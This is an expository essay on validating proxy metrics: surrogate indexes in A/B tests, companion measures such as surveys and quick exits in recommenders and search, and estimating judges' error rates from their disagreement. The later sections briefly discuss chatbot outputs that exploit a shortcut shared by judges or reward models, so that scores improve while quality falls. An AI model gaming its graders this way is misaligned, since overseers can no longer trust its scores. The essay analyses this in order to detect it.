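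Many platforms check a surrogate metric by looking at whether changes that raised it in past experiments also raised the north star metric. A strong correlation can appear even if none of the changes had any effect, so it isn't enough to show that the surrogate is reliable.

A team can create an archive of placebo tests by randomly shuffling users between the treatment and control groups. In some of these tests, the "treatment" group happens to contain a few more heavy users, who click more and stay longer, so both metrics appear to improve. In others, the control group has more heavy users, and both metrics appear to get worse. Plotted together, hundreds of these tests show an upward trend. If clicks and retention have a correlation of 0.6 across individual users, the meaningless "effects" will have a correlation of about 0.6 across tests.

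Provenzano (2026), in *The Noise Is the Signal*, writes the problem as a sum:

observed covariance = covariance of true effects + covariance of sampling errors

The first term shows whether the surrogate tracks the north star when the product changes. The second mostly reflects which kinds of users click a lot. Making a test ten times larger divides the second term by ten and leaves the first unchanged, so the problem is worst in archives of small tests of small changes.

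This noise can hide decoupling. Suppose a site starts testing clickbait, which raises clicks and lowers purchases. The true effects on clicks and purchases now have a negative covariance, say −1. Users who click a lot still buy a lot, so the sampling errors contribute a positive covariance, say +3. The estimated effects in the archive then have a covariance of +2, and clicks still appear to be a good surrogate for purchases.

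Larger tests are the simplest remedy, but platforms have a limited number of users to divide among experiments. Teams can keep only the past tests with the strongest effects, but then they learn from outliers. They can also estimate the noise covariance from user-level data and subtract it. *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues, 2023) uses a statistical model to separate true effects from noise in 307 tests at Google.

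Splitting each experiment is easier to explain. A team randomly divides the users of every past test into halves 1 and 2, each with its own treatment and control groups. It measures the surrogate's effect in half 1 and the north star's effect in half 2. The true effects are the same in both halves, but an accidental surplus of heavy users in one says nothing about the other, so the noise no longer creates a correlation. Noise in the surrogate's effects would still make the slope too shallow, and the team can correct for that with

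slope = covariance(surrogate in half 1, north star in half 2) / covariance(surrogate in half 1, surrogate in half 2)

In placebo tests, both covariances are zero on average and the formula has nothing to estimate, as should be the case.

Provenzano used the same method to show how much a shared sample can make a surrogate look better than it is. The apparent reward from an uncorrected way of choosing proxies was 0.562 when decisions and their rewards came from the same customers, and 0.249 when they came from separate customers.

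But removing the noise can make the ranking of proxies less accurate. Provenzano studied 262 experiments at the retailer Zalando and ranked 69 candidate proxies. Proxies with more shared noise also tended to be better by the split-sample measure, with a rank correlation of 0.65, so subtracting the noise discarded useful information. In simulations based on the archive, uncorrected covariances put two candidates in the right order 82% of the time. Two methods that removed all the shared noise did so 73% and 64% of the time, even though they were given the exact amount of noise to subtract.

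Provenzano explains this with two proxies whose true covariances with the north star are 1.0 and 0.8. Shared noise adds 1.0 to the better one and 0.4 to the other, so the observed values are 2.0 and 1.2. Subtracting the noise shrinks the gap from 0.8 to 0.2 but doesn't reduce the uncertainty from having few experiments, so ranking the proxies as reliably as before would take 16 times as many experiments. This argument applies to choosing between proxies. A team checking whether its current proxy still tracks the north star needs the true covariance, so it still needs the correction.

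The best surrogate also depends on the size of the test. Tripuraneni and colleagues define a proxy's quality as the correlation between its measured effect and the true long-term effect:

quality = (correlation of true effects) / √(1 + noise variance / variance of the proxy's true effects)

Suppose an insensitive metric has a true correlation of 0.9 and a noise ratio of 3, while a sensitive one has a true correlation of 0.6 and a noise ratio of 0.2. Noise reduces the correlations to 0.45 and 0.55, so the sensitive metric is the better surrogate. With ten times as many users, both noise ratios fall by a factor of ten, the reduced correlations become 0.79 and 0.59, and the insensitive metric is better. A platform with small tests may therefore have good reason to choose a surrogate that is only loosely aligned with its goal, but it should not assume that the same surrogate suits its large tests.

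In some tests a team can measure the north star, but only imprecisely. *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (Chou, 2026) derives how much weight to give the north star and the proxy when they disagree. In the paper's main simulation settings, the north star gets about 7% of the weight with 1,000 users per group and about 89% with 20,000. A disagreement in a small test is therefore weak evidence against the proxy, but in a very large test the team should usually go with the north star.

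### How often surrogates fail

*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compares effects predicted from 14 days of data with effects measured at day 63 in Netflix experiments. The surrogates were early values of the long-term outcome itself. Across 1,098 test arms (versions under test), the predictions and the measurements led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time.

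That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because most changes have no detectable effect. Using the index would have identified 65% of the arms that Netflix would have launched on the day-63 results. Amudala reports that 79% of the launch decisions based on the index were right. The other fifth or so did not hold up at day 63, although some may have been real improvements that the later measurement was too noisy to confirm. If we count only whether the two methods led to the same decision about launching, all three figures are consistent with about one arm in ten qualifying for launch on the day-63 results. A rule of never launching would then have matched the day-63 decisions 90% of the time.

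Outright reversals seem to be much less common. Most of the experts at the workshop did not consider them a widespread concern and thought the published literature exaggerates them because they make better stories. Microsoft researchers reported in 2012 that they could not find one experiment in which a significant effect later became significant in the opposite direction. Workshop participants also found that the short-term version of the north star metric is often hard to improve on with a more elaborate index.

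Reversals were more common, though, in pricing tests, in games that push players hard to spend, and in changes to content quality or relevance, where Facebook, YouTube and Bing have all published cases. Short-term engagement is most likely to be a poor guide to quality for these kinds of changes. Sigerson and colleagues also acknowledge that systematic public evidence is scarce, because platforms run few long tests and tend to reserve them for their most important changes.

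A surrogate can be worth using even if it sometimes fails. Chen simulated portfolios of 200 small tests and measured how much of the achievable benefit each method lost through bad decisions. Using only the outcomes that had already matured lost 84%, mostly by missing good changes, while the surrogate index lost 40%. When Chen made 10% of the tests reverse sign, the index's loss rose to 55%, still less than the 72% lost by PPI++. But its harmful launches rose from 0.23 to 3.16 per portfolio, compared with 0.35 for PPI++. PPI++ may be the better choice if a harmful launch does more damage than the simulation assumed, for example by permanently driving users away.

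In *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025), Netflix researchers used 123 past tests to estimate the total gain in the north star from different launch rules. A new proxy did better than the existing one, and Netflix adopted it. This kind of backtest judges a proxy by the decisions it leads to, so it doesn't require Prentice's criterion to hold, but it does require past tests that measured the north star.

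Hartog and colleagues could check the assumptions behind the index only because they had long-term results for their DoorDash tests. If surrogacy and comparability both held and the relationships were linear, treatment effects and ordinary outcomes should have followed the same trend over time. They did not, and a difference that large would occur by chance about twice in 100,000 tries.

This is why the workshop concluded that validating a surrogate index requires at least some long experiments. Historical records of untreated users are not enough, because they can't show how people behave after a change that didn't exist at the time. In a 21-month experiment on advertising at the music service Pandora, a range of methods based on such records often gave biased estimates of the long-term effect, and sometimes got its sign wrong.

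A few long tests are enough to start checking an index, but they don't support strong claims. If a platform runs 20 and sees no reversals, the true reversal rate could still be as high as 14% at the 95% confidence level. Getting that limit below 1% would take about 300 tests without a reversal. Even then, the result would apply only to the kinds of changes tested. The experts warned that an index learned from notification tests could be very misleading for changes to ranking.

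## Companion measures in recommenders and search

An operator who uses companion measures tracks several signals separately and watches for when they stop moving together, whereas a surrogate index merges early signals into one forecast. Suppose a news site optimizes clicks, but also asks a random sample of readers to rate articles and records how often people leave within seconds. When the articles get better, clicks and ratings usually rise and quick exits fall. If clicks rise while ratings drop and quick exits become more common, the site should suspect clickbait, even without expert ratings of the articles.

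The site first has to know how the measures normally move. It can take the effect of each past experiment on the proxy, p, and on one companion measure, c, and fit a line that predicts c as a + bp. For a new experiment it then calculates

z = (c − a − bp) / s

where s is the typical distance between past results and the line, including sampling error. Suppose a is zero, a 1% rise in clicks has usually come with a rise of 0.4 percentage points in the share of good ratings, and s is 0.3 points. A new style of headline raises clicks by 3% and lowers the share of good ratings by 0.5 points. The line predicted a rise of 1.2 points, so the result is 1.7 points too low and z is about −5.7, far outside the normal range.

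Estimating the relationship between quality and engagement from the items in a feed is easier than running experiments but can mislead, as Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) explain in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*. Many feeds rank items by both predicted engagement and a quality score, so an item with low predicted engagement appears only if its quality score is high. Quality and engagement will then look negatively related among the items people see, even if they are unrelated across the whole catalogue.

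Past experiments can be misleading too. If most of the site's earlier gains in clicks came from clickbait, falling ratings will look normal when clicks rise, and z will stay near zero. So the site should also check whether a companion measure has got worse, whatever the line predicts.

### What the common measures miss

| Measure | What it can reveal | What it misses or confuses |
|---|---|---|
| Item surveys | Regret or boredom after a click or a long viewing | Few people answer, wording matters, and fans rate their favourites highly |
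| Return visits | Whether people still find the service worth using | The response is slow, and people also return out of habit |
| Hides and complaints | Strong dislike of particular items | Few people bother, and organized groups can report items they want removed |
| Repeated queries | Searchers struggling to find an answer | Curious people also search more, and people who give up search less |
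| Quick exits | Titles that promise more than the page delivers | Some clickbait holds its readers, and a good short answer also ends a visit quickly |

Hides and complaints are rare. A Facebook analysis that Cunningham and colleagues cite found that people used negative reactions about 0.5% as often as positive ones. But when Facebook used those few reactions to predict what people would dislike and ranked posts accordingly, ratings on a "worth your time" survey improved by 3.3%.

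A search that ends without a click is particularly hard to interpret, because the searcher may have read the answer on the results page or given up. In *No Interaction as Indicator of Search Satisfaction*, Machmouchi describes this as one of the main difficulties in measuring success at Bing.

Companion measures can distinguish changes that affect the proxy almost equally. Blahut, Koupil and colleagues tested four ways of showing less clickbait to live users at the Czech web company Seznam.cz (*Clickbait Mitigation in Industrial Recommender System*). Two of them reduced clicks by almost the same amount, 14.7% and 14.6%. The first, which added a clickbait penalty to the recommender's training, raised reading time by 2.2% and cut immediate exits by 13.1%. The second, which used reinforcement learning, lowered reading time by 3.2% and cut immediate exits by only 6.1%, so the first looks like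 the better trade-off. Blahut and colleagues also found that some clickbait titles keep readers interested, so a low exit rate does not show that a feed is free of clickbait.

### Bing's bad search results

*Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng et al., 2012) describes a bug in a Bing experiment that gave users very poor search results. Queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%. People had to search again to find what they wanted, and they clicked more ads because the ads looked better next to the poor ordinary results. Bing's executives had set share of all searches and revenue per search as long-term goals, so a team that launched any change that raised queries and revenue would have launched the bug.

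Kohavi and colleagues locate the problem by splitting the number of queries into two parts:

queries per user = sessions per user × queries per session

Kohavi and colleagues recommend sessions per user as the main search metric to increase, since satisfied people return more often. A session is a stretch of searching that ends after 30 minutes of inactivity. Total queries are a poor target because they can rise when results get worse. Suppose someone normally has 10 sessions a month with 2 queries in each, for a total of 20. Bad results might raise queries per session to 2.25 and lower sessions to 9.8, giving about 22 queries, or 10% more, from a less satisfied user. Queries per session is also unsuitable as the main metric, because it may rise when people are struggling and fall when they have given up.

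Microsoft researchers also made search results worse on purpose and recorded which measures responded first. In *Evaluating and Predicting User Engagement Change with Degraded Search Relevance*, Song, Shi and Fu (2013) enrolled 2.2 million users for 47 days and gave half of them an older ranking algorithm that scored about 3 points lower on a ranking measure based on human ratings of relevance.

On the first day, users with the worse ranker made 3.66 distinct queries per session, compared with 3.57 in the control group, and the difference was already highly significant. The share of successful queries, meaning those that led to a click and at least 30 seconds on a page, also fell immediately. But sessions per user rose for the first three days before declining, and the decline became statistically significant only after almost two weeks. A team relying on sessions per user, the measure Kohavi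 and colleagues prefer, would at first have seen an apparent improvement. It could have detected the problem on day one by reading queries per session and the success rate together, because people who search more and succeed less are probably struggling.

The overall averages understated the harm because the old ranker often left the top few results unchanged. Song and colleagues therefore looked at about 10,000 people, split about evenly between the two groups, who first made one of some 450 badly affected queries after the third week. In the group with the old ranker, daily sessions fell by about 5% within a few days and by 20% at the worst point. Across everyone in the experiment, active days fell by only 0.3%.

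Click-through rate, the share of queries that lead to a click, was a misleading companion measure for these users. It dropped in the first week and then recovered to about the control group's level, even though the ranker had not improved. It recovered because the users had largely stopped asking hard questions. Searches for a known website, such as typing "facebook" to get to Facebook, are easy to answer, and they rose from about 40% of these users' queries to 64% by day 40. An operator can catch this by calculating the rate separately for easy and hard queries.

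Earlier session counts also predict later ones poorly. Song and colleagues trained a model to predict whether a user would have more or fewer sessions in the fourth week than in the third. With session counts alone, the model was about as accurate as chance, but with clicks, session lengths and other behaviour it was right 72% of the time. Running an experiment longer doesn't always help either. Kohavi and colleagues found that for several of Bing's key metrics, it did not narrow the confidence interval around the percentage effect.

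### Slower reversals at Facebook and YouTube

Facebook gave a random group of users a feed ranked with fewer quality terms, the parts of the ranking formula that push down items such as clickbait and pages stuffed with ads. Cunningham and colleagues report that after one month these users were more active by most metrics and saw around 0.4% more posts. After two years they were less active than other users.

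An item survey or a count of hides might have given a warning in the first month. This is a guess, because the published results cover only activity, but other Facebook evidence supports it. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that people engage more with content close to the limit of what Facebook allows, even when they say afterwards that they don't like it. An internal analysis found that when users were surveyed on whether posts were good for the world, they rated the posts with the widest reach, especially the top 1–2%, worse than average. An operator can repeat that check by sorting items by proxy score and looking for the score above which survey answers stop improving.

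In another test, Facebook stopped sending notifications that were unlikely to be relevant. Sigerson and colleagues report that time spent, the measure the company watched, fell at first but was above the control group's level after a year. The share of notifications that people opened and the number of visits they made without a prompt could have given earlier evidence that the change was good. If people had learned to ignore all notifications because of the irrelevant ones, the share opened should have risen within days. More unprompted visits would have been stronger evidence, though the increase might have taken months to appear.

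Instagram had a related problem with clicks on notifications. Some people would have opened the app anyway, so a click doesn't show that the notification brought them there. Meta (2022) describes a model that estimates how much each notification changes what a person does. Instagram used it to send substantially fewer notifications than it had with a model of click rates, and user engagement did not decline.

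YouTube lowered the ranking of videos that it classified as "trashy" or "tabloid-style". Cunningham and colleagues report that watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but had recovered after three months, and then rose above that of a comparison group without the change. Ratings of individual videos could have shown within those three weeks that the lost viewing had little value. YouTube has since described a suitable measure, valued watchtime, which counts only time people spend on videos they rate four or five stars out of five. If total watch time falls slightly while valued watchtime rises, the change is probably worth continuing.

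### When offline scores stop predicting live results

Developers usually can't test every new recommender on live users, so they first score it offline on past data. They hide some of the items each user chose, have the recommender suggest a short list, and count how often the hidden items appear on it, a score called recall. Recall is also a proxy, and live results can serve as its companion measure.

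Offline scores stop tracking live results for several reasons. Users' tastes change and new items arrive, but the test data stay the same. The data also record reactions only to what the old system displayed. If a new recommender suggests a better film that the old one never showed, the suggestion counts as a miss because nobody could have clicked on it. A recommender that favours popular items gets an inflated score because the old system gave those items more exposure. Finally, the live recommender changes what people want and what the next dataset contains, for instance by showing people the same topic until they are bored with it.

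Kasalický, Alves and Kordík (2023), in *Bridging Offline-Online Evaluation with a Time-dependent and Popularity Bias-free Offline Metric*, compared offline recall with live clicks on five commercial sites, including a pet store, a fashion shop and a video streaming service. They ran five versions of a recommender on each site for 18 days. The version with the best recall also got the most clicks 12.86% of the time, although a random choice would have been right 20% of the time. When they used only earlier choices to predict later ones and gave less credit for popular items, the success rate rose to 34.29%.

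These percentages are less precise than they look. Kasalický and colleagues tried 14 list lengths on each of five sites, and the two figures match 9 and 24 successes out of 70. Those results come from only 25 live recommenders, so they are far from independent, and ordinary recall may not be worse than chance. They also chose the best popularity penalty after seeing the live results. The experiment still gives a good reason to distrust small differences in offline scores, at least for predicting clicks.

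Offline scores look more reliable in simulation. Krauth, Dean and colleagues (*Do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance in Recommender Systems?*, 2020) compared eleven recommenders in six simulated environments and found that better offline scores generally went with better ratings from simulated users, although beyond some point further offline gains brought very little. They drew their offline data at random from all pairs of users and items, which removed the bias towards whatever an old system had shown. Real logs contain that bias, so offline scores probably predict user ratings less well on a real platform.

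An operator can monitor the gap by recording the offline and live gains from every launch. If offline gains stay the same size while live gains shrink towards zero, either the offline score has stopped tracking quality or the recommender has little room left to improve. Showing randomly chosen items in a small share of traffic helps tell these apart, because it produces test data that the recommender did not select. If a new recommender beats the old one on the usual logs but not on the random sample, the usual offline score is probably misleading.

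### Surveys as a check on engagement

In 2026, Meta described using surveys to check how well its signals identified what people wanted to watch on Reels, Facebook's short-video service. It showed randomly chosen viewers a video and asked them to rate, on a five-point scale, how well it matched their interests. When the existing rules for inferring interests labelled a video a match, viewers agreed 48.3% of the time.

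Whether that is bad depends on how many of the videos were matches. Meta also reports that the rules were right 59.5% of the time overall and found 45.4% of the true matches. The three figures imply that about 39% of the videos were matches, so the rules were only modestly more precise than random labelling, which would have had a precision of 39%. If a platform repeated this survey every month, a fall in precision while watch time kept rising would be a direct sign that watch time had stopped tracking quality.

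Meta then trained a model on the survey answers, and it reached a precision of 63.2%. After Meta added the model's predictions to the ranking, low survey ratings fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2% in a test with more than 10 million users.

The best question may depend on what the operator wants to predict. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) asked people how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like the one they had just seen. They collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries and tested whether an answer helped predict whether the person would watch videos the next day. A model using people's past and current behaviour was right 78% of the time, and adding the answer raised that to 83%. The answers also overlapped little with likes, clicks and other engagement signals, which is what an operator wants from a companion measure.

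Adding viewers' answers about whether a video matched their interests did not significantly improve the prediction of next-day viewing, and neither did adding their answers about whether it was worth their time. Yet Meta reports that retention improved when it ranked videos with a model trained on the interest question. These results are compatible because answers that poorly predict who will return the next day can still help a platform choose videos that make people slightly more likely to return. Next-day viewing is also a weak test of long-term satisfaction, since it partly reflects habit.

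A survey can sometimes show which behaviour to watch. In *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied two responses between interest and rejection, which they call *hesitation* (being unsure whether an item is interesting) and *tolerance* (continuing with an item after realizing that it isn't). In two surveys, of 6,644 and 3,864 people, nearly all respondents had experienced hesitation, and people said that tolerance repeatedly frustrated them and wasted their time. An ordinary log would record many of these experiences as successful clicks.

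Zou and colleagues then looked for behavioural signs of tolerance, such as clicking on a product without buying it or watching only a little of a video. On shopping and short-video platforms, people who showed more of these signs became less active. After a video platform stopped counting such behaviour as ordinary interest when it trained its recommender, next-day retention rose by up to 0.67%, the largest gain among several deployments. The signs are imperfect, since people also click on products to compare prices. But an operator who can't run surveys all the time could track the share of clicks that end this way and investigate if it rises along with total clicks.

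### Bias and small samples

Survey answers come from a small and unusual group, but this matters less for spotting a change than for measuring quality on an absolute scale. If 60% of viewers are satisfied, and 2% of satisfied viewers and 1% of dissatisfied ones answer a survey, then 75% of the answers will be positive, far above the true 60%. If true satisfaction falls to 50% at the same response rates, positive answers fall to 67%, so the survey still shows the decline.

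A change in the bias can hide a fall in satisfaction. If the new feed irritates dissatisfied viewers so much that only 0.5% of them answer, 80% of the answers will be positive, and the survey will show an improvement even though satisfaction has fallen. The response rate will also drop, from 1.6% to 1.25%, so an operator should watch it as well as the answers. Bakhshi and colleagues weighted survey answers to match the wider population on age, location and activity, among other things. This helps correct for differences the platform can observe, but not for irritation that doesn't appear in the data.

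Surveys have an advantage over most engagement data because a platform can offer them to people at random, whereas a small fraction of users produces a large share of all clicks and comments. But the number of answers seriously limits what a survey can detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a one-percentage-point change in a satisfaction rate near 60%, an experiment needs about 38,000 answers in each group. For a change of a tenth of a point, it needs almost 4 million in each group.

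Broad survey questions are the hardest to use because most ranking changes barely affect the answers. Cunningham and colleagues quote a Facebook document that called measures of general sentiment "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions". Answers to questions about a particular video or a specific bad experience change more readily, but they depend on careful wording. "Worth your time" is such a low bar that it barely separates acceptable videos from excellent ones. YouTube once dealt with this by offering mostly positive options, up to "absolutely outstanding". Changing the wording would break the comparison with earlier answers, so an operator should run both versions together for a while.

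### When the companion becomes a target

Meta put its survey models into its ranking formula, and so did Bakhshi and colleagues. This is sensible if the survey measures something that clicks don't, but it makes the survey less useful as a warning. The platform can't survey everyone about every video, so it ranks by predicted answers, and videos whose answers the model overestimates will move up the feed. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its predictions typically had a correlation of only about 0.2 with the real answers, which is low enough to allow many such errors. The models also rely heavily on engagement data, so they can repeat the mistakes that the survey was supposed to reveal.

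Real answers from a random sample are still useful for checking the predictions. Suppose the model predicts that 70% of viewers will like the videos it promotes, and about 70% of viewers liked similar videos before launch. If only 60% like the promoted videos after launch, the ranking is probably selecting videos that the model overrates.

Even viewers' actual survey answers can improve without any gain in quality once creators benefit from them. Bergen and Shaw (2019) report in *YouTube Now Tracks 'Quality Watch Time'* that loyal viewers usually give their favourite stars glowing survey responses, including stars whose videos trouble critics and advertisers. A channel that critics accused of promoting white supremacy had more than 30 times as many likes as dislikes on its latest videos. Groups of viewers have also coordinated dislikes and bad survey responses to punish videos.

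YouTube has changed its recommendation target several times. In 2012 it moved from clicks towards watch time to discourage clickbait, and retention eventually rose. But critics inside and outside the company said that watch time rewarded outlandish and offensive videos. In 2016 YouTube began using surveys, shares and likes to make recommendations more satisfying, and by 2019 it was trying to define "quality watch time". Chatbot developers face the same difficulty, as OpenAI found when it added users' thumbs-up ratings to the training signal for a 2025 update to GPT-4o.

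An operator can keep one survey question out of the ranking formula and every model that feeds it. This helps, but answers to two questions about the same video are rarely independent. Bakhshi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.63 between people's average answers to their questions about returning and about whether a video was worth their time. Ranking by one will therefore tend to raise the other, including when people overrate a video for the same reason on both. Complaints are further removed from survey answers, and reported content fell by 1.36% in Bakhshi and colleagues' live test. But their ranking model used negative feedback as an input, so that result is not a fully independent check either.

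## Disagreement between models as an estimate of error

A developer who grades a chatbot's outputs with several judges can learn about the judges' accuracy by counting how often they disagree. Unlike companion measures, this doesn't depend on people coming back, complaining or answering surveys. When two judges give opposite verdicts on an answer, one of them is wrong. With some further assumptions, the developer can use the disagreement rate to estimate how often each judge is wrong. If that error rate rises during training, the judges' grades are becoming a worse guide to quality.

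Researchers developed most of these methods for classifiers. The methods apply to judges because a judge that passes or fails an answer, or picks the better of two, is also a classifier.

### Solving for error rates

Platanios, Blum and Mitchell (2014), in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, show how to get error rates from agreement rates. Suppose judges i and j pass or fail each answer. They are wrong on shares e_i and e_j of the answers, and both are wrong on a share e_ij. With only two possible verdicts, they agree whenever both are right or both are wrong. Both are right on a share 1 − e_i − e_j + e_ij, so their agreement rate is

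a_ij = 1 − e_i − e_j + 2e_ij

The operator can count a_ij without labels but doesn't know any of the error rates. If the judges err independently, e_ij is just e_i times e_j, which leaves

a_ij = 1 − e_i − e_j + 2e_i e_j

Two judges give one equation with two unknowns, which isn't enough. Three judges give three equations with three unknowns, and these are easy to solve in the form

2a_ij − 1 = (1 − 2e_i)(1 − 2e_j)

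Suppose judges 1 and 2 agree on 74% of answers, judges 1 and 3 on 66%, and judges 2 and 3 on 62%. The left-hand sides are then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the two that involve judge 1 and dividing by the third gives

(1 − 2e_1)² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64

So 1 − 2e_1 is 0.8, and judge 1 is wrong on 10% of answers. The same steps give 20% for judge 2 and 30% for judge 3.

The square root could also be −0.8, which gives error rates of 90%, 80% and 70%. Reversing every verdict leaves the agreement rates unchanged, so the operator has to assume that the judges are right more often than not. That assumption is reasonable for ordinary outputs, but less reasonable for outputs selected from thousands because the judges scored them highly.

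Independence is the harder assumption to defend. Three copies of one judge, all wrong on the same 30% of answers, have e_ij = 0.3, so their agreement rate is 1 − 0.3 − 0.3 + 0.6 = 1. An operator who assumes independence will solve (1 − 2e)² = 1 and conclude that all three judges are perfect.

Judges also look more accurate than they are when they share some of their errors. For example, three judges might each make independent mistakes on 10% of ordinary answers but all misjudge every answer that uses a particular shortcut.

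| Answers with the shortcut | True error rate | Agreement between two judges | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 82% | 10% |
| 20% | 28% | 85.6% | 7.8% |
| 50% | 55% | 91% | 4.7% |

As training spreads the shortcut, the judges get worse and their estimated error rate improves.

Platanios and colleagues tested the method on NELL, a system that reads web pages and sorts phrases into categories such as rivers and beverages. Its classifiers rely on different evidence, such as the adjectives or verbs near a phrase. When the researchers used three classifiers and assumed that their errors were independent, the estimated error rates were off by 2.82 percentage points on average, which is a lot because the true rates in several categories were below 10%. Some estimates also fell outside the possible range. NELL's designers had worked hard to make the classifiers err independently,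 but on average pairs of them were wrong together about nine times as often as they would be if their errors were independent.

An impossible estimate at least tells the operator that the assumption has failed. A plausible estimate doesn't show that it holds.

Platanios and colleagues then dropped strict independence. Four classifiers have 11 agreement rates (one for each pair, each group of three and the whole set) but 15 unknown error rates, counting joint errors. Many solutions fit, so the method picks the one whose errors are closest to independent. This cut the average miss to 0.49 points, although some of the gain may have come from adding the fourth classifier. It also ranked the classifiers correctly in all 15 categories. On a harder task, working out from brain scans which passage of a novel someone was reading, the average miss was 10.97 points with four classifiers and 4.36 with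 eight.

The relaxed method still fails for three copies of one judge. Error rates of zero fit their perfect agreement and satisfy independence exactly, so the method estimates that the copies make no errors.

A later paper, also called *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Poon and colleagues, 2017), handles some shared mistakes better by adding logical constraints, such as that some categories exclude each other. If every classifier labels a phrase as both a city and a fruit, at least one of those labels is wrong even though the classifiers agree. The constraints can't reveal a shared mistake that violates none of them.

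### Two networks trained alike

In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of image classifiers with the same design and training data, differing only in some random choice, such as their starting weights. On new images, the two networks disagreed about as often as each one was wrong. This is surprising because two such networks might be expected to make mostly the same mistakes, which would make their disagreement useless for estimating error. Nakkiran and Bansal had earlier seen the same match between disagreement and error in networks trained on separate data, and Jiang and colleagues call it the generalization disagreement equality.

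If both networks have an error rate of e, they could disagree on anything from none of the images, if they make identical mistakes, to a share 2e, if they never err on the same image. These are the averages for networks trained on 10,000 images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories:

| What differed between the networks | Error rate | Disagreement rate |
|---|---|---|
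| Starting weights | 33.7% | 30.7% |
| Order of the training images | 33.5% | 30.2% |
| Training images | 34.1% | 35.4% |
| Training images and starting weights | 33.6% | 34.8% |

Disagreement also tracked the small differences in error that came from changing a network's width or depth.

Jiang and colleagues prove that the equality holds if the networks are calibrated as a group. Suppose we train a very large number of networks that differ only in their random choices. For each image, let q be the share of networks that choose category A over category B. The group is calibrated if, among all images with the same q, a share q really belong to A.

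Pick two of these networks at random. The chance that they disagree about an image is the chance that one says A and the other B:

q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q)

One network's error rate on these images is also 2q(1 − q). A share q of the images belong to A, and the network mislabels each with probability 1 − q. The remaining 1 − q belong to B, and it mislabels each with probability q. If 80% of the networks predict A, for example, the disagreement and error rates are both 32%. Averaging over all values of q shows that the two rates are equal across the whole dataset. In a calibrated group, a second random network's prediction matches the first's as often as the true label does, so it can replace the true label when estimating error.

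When calibration is imperfect, error and disagreement can differ by at most a particular measure of the calibration error. For networks with different starting weights, that measure was about 0.098 and the actual difference was 0.030.

But the operator can't tell whether the group is calibrated on new data. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, point out that the disagreement rate is the error rate the networks would have if their probabilities were right. Suppose there are two categories, and A is correct for 70% of some inputs, but only 20% of the networks say A. Two networks then disagree 32% of the time, while each is wrong 62% of the time. Checking calibration requires labels for the new data, and anyone who has those can measure the error directly. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this, and suggest that calibration may be safe to assume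 only when the new data resemble the training data.

Kirsch and Gal tested 25 networks trained on CIFAR-10. The networks were less well calibrated on images they disagreed about more, even within CIFAR-10. Their calibration was markedly worse on a dataset that added pictures of the same ten categories from another source. Jiang and colleagues trained networks on one style of image and tested them on another. When the networks were pretrained on a large image collection, disagreement roughly equaled test error for most combinations of photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. The exceptions were training on photographs and testing on cartoons or sketches, and training on sketches and testing on photographs.

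Relying on a single pair is also riskier when the data has changed. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) compares 1,000 ImageNet training runs. On ordinary test images, accuracy varied between runs about as much as it would if each network's errors were independent from image to image. On shifted images it varied more, because some networks were genuinely better than others. An operator who expects a shift should therefore average the disagreement over several pairs.

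A reward model that picks the better of two answers is a two-category classifier, so a developer could train two of them with different random seeds and count how often they disagree. The equality between disagreement and error would be most believable early in the chatbot's training, when its answers still resemble those in the preference data. Later answers are ones that scored well with a reward model, sometimes undeservedly, and there is little reason to expect calibration to hold on answers selected this way.

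### Attempts to handle shifted data

In 2021 and 2022, several groups looked for accuracy estimates that would be more reliable on new kinds of data. The simplest approach takes a classifier's average confidence as its accuracy, but neural networks are often overconfident on unfamiliar inputs. The threshold method of Garg and colleagues, described earlier, uses confidence only to sort examples above and below a cut-off. The method can measure confidence by the top category's probability or by entropy, which reflects how the probability is spread over all categories. With either measure, it counts a confident mistake as a correct answer.

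Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, compare many networks at once. Other researchers had plotted networks' accuracy on old data against their accuracy on new data, rescaled both axes with the inverse of the normal curve (written Φ⁻¹), and often found a straight line. Baek and colleagues noticed that when this happens, the agreement rates between pairs of networks fall on nearly the same line. Agreement doesn't require labels, so an operator can fit the line to agreement rates and then use it to predict accuracy:

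Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = a · Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) + b

For photographs with artificial fog, the agreement rates gave a = 0.870 and b = −0.239. These values predict that a network with 95% accuracy on clear photographs will have about 88% on foggy ones. The line fitted to the true labels gives 87%.

Baek and colleagues compared their full method, which also uses each network's own agreement rates on the new data, with several others. These are the average misses in percentage points for three of them:

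| New data | Agreement-on-the-line | Thresholded confidence | Plain disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs with added fog | 1.45 | 1.78 | 3.47 |
| Newly collected ImageNet photographs | 2.06 | 1.14 | 6.70 |
| Satellite images | 1.30 | 1.53 | 8.99 |
| Images of cancer tissue | 5.47 | 11.93 | 6.79 |
| Wildlife camera images | 4.95 | 12.12 | 7.35 |

For the tissue and wildlife images, neither accuracy nor agreement followed a line, and every method in the table did badly. But an operator using agreement-on-the-line would have seen that the agreement rates were scattered and known to distrust the estimate, a warning the other methods don't give. The two lines seem to match only for neural networks, as they did not match for older classifiers such as random forests.

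The method also works, a little less accurately, with checkpoints saved while training a single network. Its estimates of accuracy during training were then off by an average of 2.19 percentage points on one set of newly collected photographs and 3.61 on another. A developer could therefore try it without training dozens of models. But none of these datasets contained inputs optimized to fool the networks. If every network relied on the same shortcut, their agreement could stay high and still follow a straight line while accuracy dropped.

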